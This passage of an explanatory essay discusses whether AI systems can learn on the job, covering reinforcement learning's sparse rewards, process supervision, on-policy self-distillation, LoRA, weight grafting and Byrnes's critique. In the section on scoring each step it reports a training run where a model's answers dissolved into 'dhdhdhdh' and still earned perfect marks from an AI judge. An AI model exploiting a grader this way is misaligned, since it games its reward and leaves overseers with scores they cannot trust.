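−0.03 × log₂(0.03) − 0.97 × log₂(0.97) ≈ 0.19 bits

however long the attempt was. All 100 results together carry about 19 bits, only slightly more than the 17-bit maximum for a single token of Llama 3's pretraining text. If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, the model has written a million tokens to get them.

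The bit count makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is. The reward is only used to select among attempts the model has already written, and those can contain long, useful chains of reasoning. A few bits are enough to distinguish a good method from several bad ones.

The wrong turns are also less of a problem than they seem. If a dead end has no effect on whether an attempt succeeds, it will turn up at the same rate in successes and failures, and the pushes will cancel on average, since 0.03 × 5.69 is about equal to 0.97 × 0.18. If it makes success less likely, it will turn up less often in successes, and training will discourage it overall.

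This averaging can take many attempts. Suppose a bad habit cuts the success rate from 4% to 2% and appears in half of 100 attempts. We would expect one success with the habit and two without it. But about 40% of the time, chance alone would give the attempts with the habit at least as many successes as the others. With 2,000 attempts, the expected counts are 20 and 40, and chance would almost never reverse their order.

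Karpathy's complaint is therefore a good argument that reinforcement learning is noisy and expensive, but a poor one that it can't work. Companies can afford the attempts when a computer checks them, and RLVR has since helped produce major mathematical results, including the Millennium Prize solution that impressed Patel. These results also count against Sutton's June 2026 claim, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. In mathematics, though, a proof checker can evaluate them, so Sutton could still be right about fields that have no comparable checker.

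This drawback matters much more for learning on the job. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy said that to practice a task, an AI must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. An AI that edits Patel's videos has none of these. It gets one try at each episode, and Patel and his audience judge the result. A human editor learns from that one try by working out which parts went well, and Karpathy said that language models had no equivalent of this review.

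Karpathy believes people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Some critics think he understates its role. Mowshowitz finds that he predicts people's behaviour, including his own, better when he assumes they also use it for thinking. Greenblatt made a similar argument against Patel. The reply to both is that people need far fewer attempts than models do.

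### Why it is hard to score each step

An obvious remedy is to reward good steps as well as good answers, which researchers call process supervision. Patel asked why it hadn't become the standard method, and Karpathy said that nobody knows how to give partial credit automatically. Software can easily check a final answer by comparing it with the correct one, but it has no such reference for a half-finished solution.

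AI companies have tried using a second language model to judge a model's answers during training. Karpathy warned that a judge with billions of weights always has blind spots, and that reinforcement learning will find them. He recalled a training run in which a model's scores jumped to perfect, as if it had solved all of mathematics. When the researchers read its answers, each began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen such text in its own training and gave it full marks.

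The researchers could teach the judge that "dhdhdhdh" deserves zero, but the new judge would have other blind spots. Karpathy thought such a judge might be usable for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He suggested that repeated repairs might make the blind spots harder to find, but he wasn't sure.

Sutton prefers an older solution called temporal difference learning. The agent learns a value function, which predicts how well things will eventually turn out, and treats any change in that prediction as an immediate reward. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, then captures a piece and raises its estimate to 70%. The 20-point rise reinforces the capture long before the game ends. Sutton told Patel that a startup founder learns the same way over ten years, since each sign of progress makes success look more likely.

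He also rejected the idea that all learning has to come from reward. His ideal agent also has a model of the world, which it improves by comparing what it expected with everything it then sees and hears. If that worked, the agent could learn a great deal from a day at the office without anyone scoring it.

A value function and an AI judge can both be wrong, but real outcomes keep correcting the value function, while a fixed judge gets no such correction. For example, if a chess program overrates captures, it will start losing games its value function predicted it would win. The weakness of Sutton's approach is that these corrections can take years. A chess program can also play millions of games, while few people start more than a handful of companies. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy said he didn't find temporal difference learning a convincing account of how people handle such distant goals,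 and he suspected that they do something other than reinforcement learning.

### The decade of agents

Karpathy forecast "the decade of agents" in response to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He compared agents to an employee or an intern, and told Patel that nobody was hiring Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for such a role because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't use a computer well, and didn't remember what people told them. Patel's argument rests mainly on the last of these weaknesses. Karpathy expected fixing them all to take about ten years.

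This is a high standard for the word "agent". Willison agreed that AI able to learn continually and replace human workers was not coming in 2025, but pointed out that good coding agents had already arrived. Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long a timeline for useful agents, and a more reasonable one for full AGI, though still too slow.

Patel asked why it should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said that he had spent about 15 years seeing how people's predictions about AI turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me". The estimate is an experienced researcher's intuition, with no calculation behind it that anyone could check.

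As evidence for steady progress, Karpathy described rebuilding a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits, which he had done a few years earlier. Updating it with 33 years of better algorithms halved its error rate, but to go further he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and he expected them to keep improving at roughly the same pace.

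Mowshowitz disputed both parts of this. He argued that companies can often make up for one weak component by spending more on the others. He also thought it strange to expect only as much progress between 2025 and 2035 as in the previous ten years, since AI was already speeding up AI research. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports him on the second point.

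Karpathy's doubts about agents also came from using them. He had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. It took him a little over a month, and agents were little help. Nanochat trains on eight processors that have to share their gradients. Most programmers use a standard tool for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions. They did better at routine code and at rewriting one component in Rust. Karpathy didn't know Rust well, but he had a working version and tests to check the result against.

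Patel suggested that this weakened the case for expecting AI to automate AI research soon, since research means writing code nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer" than other people's.

This part of his case went out of date within months. In March 2026 Karpathy said on another podcast that he had typed almost no code since December. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that he used to write about 80% of his code himself and leave the rest to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, and the agents' share kept growing.

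The change weakens the one reason for a long timeline that Karpathy had tied to his own work, but it has less bearing on his other reasons. He was still telling the agents what to build, and an agent can write excellent code from instructions without remembering anything from the previous week.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he would help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, the kind of work he had thought agents were worst at. He wrote that he expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative". That doesn't reveal whether he still expects agents to take a decade, because a researcher could want the job if they thought AI was about to automate the field or if they expected Claude to help with another ten years of hard problems.

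## Can current methods be extended to learn on the job?

In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel described AI companies as betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments will produce general skills, such as keeping at an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes. He estimated that models are a millionth as sample-efficient in training as people, but gave no calculation. Supporters of the bet answer that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care more about how well the model learns within a session, which keeps improving.

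Patel doubts that practice environments can cover most jobs. Like Karpathy, he argues that a task suits this kind of training only if it is easy to restart and repeat (he calls this "grindable") as well as easy to check. He thinks the need for repetition partly explains why AI has been slower to master ordinary computer use than coding. Software can easily check whether an agent bought the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase. Companies can build imitation websites for practice, and Patel expects coding agents to make that much easier. Nobody can build a replayable copy of an election or a court case, and it may take years to learn which decisions in a new business were good.

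The bet could still succeed if skills from practice environments carry over to such jobs. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that poor generalization combined with a failure to solve continual learning could prevent superintelligence by 2036. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice. If he is wrong, an AI will have to learn from the small amount of experience each job provides, and will need somewhere to store what it learns.

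### Longer context and written notes

The simplest plan is to keep the weights fixed and enlarge the context window. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their pay, so a window that held six months of work might be enough for a model to learn a job.

Six months of speech would take up far less memory than six months of video. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* equated ten million tokens with a year of speech by someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. Six months of that speech, or five million tokens, would need a cache of about 1.6 terabytes in Llama 3 70B, or about 80 gigabytes if engineers could shrink it twentyfold without losing anything important. Patel puts video at around a million tokens an hour, so six months of full-time video editing, or roughly 1,000 hours, would come to a billion tokens. That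 would need a cache of about 330 terabytes, or 16 terabytes after the same reduction.

Karpathy told Patel that very long context windows might rely on sparse attention, in which the model attends to only some of the earlier tokens. He saw an early version in the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2. Sparse attention reduces the work of reading the cache, but the model still has to store any token it might need later.

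Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model can get worse when a company trains it on short context windows and then serves it with long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically extend to long ones. If so, a company might need to train models on tasks that last for months, which are very hard to repeat many times in training.

Patel's deeper objection is that people learn a job by compressing their experience into intuitions, rather than by remembering all of it. He and Karpathy both think this compression is an advantage. A longer context window preserves the transcript without compressing it in this way.

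Written notes do compress information, and products already use them. In a sponsor's message for his September 2026 episode, Patel says his team uses an agent called Grok Bot to review rough cuts of interviews. It suggests edits based on a file of his preferences and sends him possible clips. An advertisement is weak evidence that the edits are good, but the method is close to what Mowshowitz recommended in 2025. Patel still doubts that an AI can build up skills by passing itself notes, for the reason he gave in his saxophone analogy.

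### Training one model on everyone's feedback

Some models already update their weights after release. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers as they type, learns from which suggestions they accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective, and every user gets the same improved model.

Patel says every successful product of this kind has had to learn the same thing across millions of users, because gradient descent needs so many examples. A programmer who judged 1,000 suggestions a day would take about 1,100 years to match one day of Cursor's data. A model trained this way can therefore learn habits that programmers share, but it would learn very little about a single company's customs.

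Patel still thinks AI companies waste a great deal by not learning from ordinary use. He estimates that they use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and only this work shows what people want and which mistakes models make in real organisations.

### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

Karpathy compares the missing step to sleep. During the day, he says, a person builds up something like a context window, and sleep distils part of it into the brain's weights. He wants models to review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on that material. Each user might have their own small set of changed weights, perhaps a LoRA.

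LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a large weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the original 67 million. A company could afford to store a separate set of thin matrices for each customer. But a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that customers would have to start over whenever the company replaced the main model. The company could keep the old sessions and repeat the training, at extra cost.

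Engineers also need a training target. Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) to training on the session's transcript, because nobody gets better at a job by memorizing every word of every day. OPSD uses one model in two roles. The teacher gets a task and everything in the session's context, while the student gets only the task. As the student's attempt is processed, the software compares the teacher's and student's predictions for each token and adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own writing, so the training corrects mistakes it actually makes.

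The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = sum over all tokens v of S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

The loss adds this up over every token in the attempt. Suppose that after a week with Patel, the teacher has learned that he dislikes slow openings. When both predict the next word of an editing plan, the teacher gives "cut" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.2. Treating all other words as one alternative, the divergence is

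0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 0.83 nats

A nat is about 1.44 bits. If training raises the student's figure to 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.10.

A pass-or-fail reward gives one number for a whole attempt, while OPSD makes one comparison per token, or 2,000 in a 2,000-token attempt. OPSD needs no automatic check of the result, so it could apply to work that only a person can judge. But the student can learn only what the teacher already worked out in context. If the teacher wrongly concluded that Patel likes long introductions, the student will learn the same mistake.

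The teacher's advice also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward.

He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and distil the week into its weights if it gets a thumbs up. A single rating is a crude filter, since any bad habits the AI picked up in a good week would be distilled too.

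### Tests of learning without forgetting

Patel expects OPSD to share reinforcement learning's advantage of changing a model only as much as the task requires. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the main evidence that reinforcement learning has this advantage in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

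The model forgot more the further training moved its predictions on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A toy experiment shows why the methods differ. The researchers trained a small network to recognise clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Fine-tuning made the network match an arbitrary set of correct labels. With reinforcement learning, the network could keep the correct answers it already favoured, and it forgot less about clothes. It forgot even less when the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions.

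Divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy network and 71% in the Qwen models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 in a separate set of experiments, or about 27% of the variation.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested OPSD itself on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, using expert examples as the teacher's context. The model solved 42% of tool-use problems alone and 100% when given a matching example, so it had much to learn from the teacher. They then trained one model on science, tool use and medicine in turn. With OPSD, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to the next.

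They also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which had happened after its training data ended:

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in context | 91% | 100% |

With self-distillation, the model did almost as well using only its weights as it did with the article in its context window. That is much better than the "hazy recollection" Karpathy described, although the researchers first expanded the articles into a set of questions and answers about five times as long.

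The method worked better in larger models. On science questions it trailed fine-tuning at 3 billion weights but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. This fits the idea that the student can learn only as much as the teacher picks up in context. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning. The method also relied on expert examples, whereas an AI editor would have to learn mostly from noisy material such as user conversations, which Shenfeld and colleagues left to future work.

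Self-distillation did badly on a longer sequence of tasks. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. They compared Self-Distillation Policy Optimization with GRPO. The first is the form of OPSD that Epoch AI's agents failed to reinvent, and the second is a type of RLVR that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. After the first stage, self-distillation scored 56% on competition mathematics and GRPO scored 45%. By the end, self-distillation's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, barely above the original 33%, and its tool-use score was 10%. A version with a faster-changing teacher fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its starting point in every category.

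Wang and colleagues think the student in OPSD copies too much from the teacher, picking up formatting habits and needless detours along with useful knowledge. If training keeps updating the teacher from the student, the two reinforce each other's quirks. They also proved that OPSD generally changes a model more than necessary to reach a given success rate, which counts against Patel's hope that it would change a model as little as reinforcement learning does.

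The conflicting results may come partly from differences in the context given to the teacher. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine kinds of context. Drift per token varied over a range 5.1 times as wide when they changed the type of context (a demonstration, feedback or a rephrasing) as when they changed its source.

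A rival method does without the student's attempts altogether. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, fine-tune an earlier saved copy of the model, called the donor, and transfer the change:

new weights = current weights + λ × (fine-tuned donor − donor)

Here λ is a number up to 1 that shrinks the change. Wu and colleagues argue that a fully trained model learns new material using the same weights that support its existing skills, and that an earlier copy does this less. They call the method grafting. When the new material is very different from the old, they also block changes to the most sensitive weights.

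They tested grafting on 1,125 invented facts, each phrased in eight ways, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model learned nearly all of them and kept its mathematical ability. With fine-tuning, it learned as many facts but got worse at mathematics. With OPSD, it kept its mathematical ability but learned fewer facts. Grafting also trained about ten times as fast per step in a larger model. However, every method included 1,533 mathematics solutions in the training data, and mathematics was the only old skill they measured, so the result is little evidence about skills that aren't practised during training.

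OPSD's weakness with new facts depends partly on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the teacher gives an unfamiliar name a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.001. With the formula above, the pull towards the name is tiny because it scales with the student's low probability. Swapping the student and teacher in the formula makes the pull about a hundred times as strong. Wu and colleagues found that OPSD learned many more facts with the swapped formula, and Shenfeld and colleagues also got their best results with it.

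### Practising in dreams

Karpathy's idea of sleep includes both storing the day's experience and thinking it over. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with both stages. Some blocks of its weights update often and others rarely. During sleep, the system activates fresh weights in the slower blocks and distils recent lessons into them, leaving the older weights unchanged. It then "dreams", using reinforcement learning to generate practice material to rehearse what it has just learned. The researchers report that sleep helped with new facts, long texts and continual learning.

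Patel proposes a more ambitious approach, in which an AI would use large amounts of computing power to build a simulation of its workplace, then practise there and update its weights. He cites EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, as a precedent. It would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar game after each had played for two hours. It needs so little real play because it simulates dozens of moves for every one it makes in the game.

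Patel acknowledges that an Atari game is much easier to simulate than an office. The game also shows a score, which EfficientZero can use to detect errors in its simulation. An AI editor that practised on a simulated Patel would be training on its own guesses about his taste, and more practice could make it more confident in a wrong guess.

Another obstacle, according to Karpathy, is that a model's outputs are "silently collapsed", meaning that each looks fine but together they cover very little of what a person might say. He says ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. A model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter will produce much the same reflection each time, and it gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output. Developers could reward variety, but Karpathy thinks the model might then drift into rare words or a private language.

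Training a model on its own output can work when something outside the model filters that output. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model made up to 32 attempts at each math problem and trained on one verified solution for each problem it solved. In another, a copy that could see the correct solutions wrote reasoning for the model to learn from. Across these tests, grafting roughly doubled the model's score on hard new problems and raised its scores on older ones. Dreaming therefore looks most promising for jobs where the AI can check its practice against something real, such as a company's past decisions and their results.

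### Does continual learning need a new algorithm?

Karpathy thinks AI in ten years will probably still be a neural network trained by gradient descent, though much bigger and somewhat different in design. Patel also doubts that the network's design is the main obstacle, since researchers already have several ways to shrink the cache or select from it. He suspects the problem is the loss function, because nobody has settled what a model should learn from a session.

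Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model trained to imitate can't become a continual learner just by imitating one. In his example, a Transformer watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights after each step. The Transformer's weights are fixed once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce all those changes in its internal activity alone. Byrnes accepts that it could imitate a few steps of learning, as von Oswald and colleagues showed, but he doesn't think it could imitate millions that build on one another.

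Byrnes applies the same reasoning to long context. Suppose a language model were trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts the model couldn't build on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices, and it would have to work through the whole chain of ideas again for every token it wrote, in a limited number of layers. A student who spent weeks on the book would be able to follow the later chapters because her understanding would change as she read.

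One commenter replied that the model could write down each insight as it went and start later steps from those notes. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that the notes would only add to the textbook, which the model must still decipher in a single pass. The commenter also doubted that AI research needs learning this deep, because many easy improvements that use existing concepts remain. Nobody in the exchange had run the linear algebra experiment.

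The argument seriously challenges relying on context and notes, but it doesn't rule out OPSD or grafting, which change the weights by gradient descent. Byrnes says separately that open-ended self-distillation won't work for language models either. When a commenter asked why, he wrote "Time will tell!" and declined to argue the point.

His reasoning does apply to OPSD indirectly, because a teacher that can't understand eigenvectors in context can't pass that understanding on. Training in rounds might get around this. A model could learn about matrices in one session, distil that into its weights, and start the next session ready to learn about eigenvectors, much as the student does over several weeks. But it would have to go through many rounds without degrading, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation had lost most of its earlier gains in mathematics by the fourth round.
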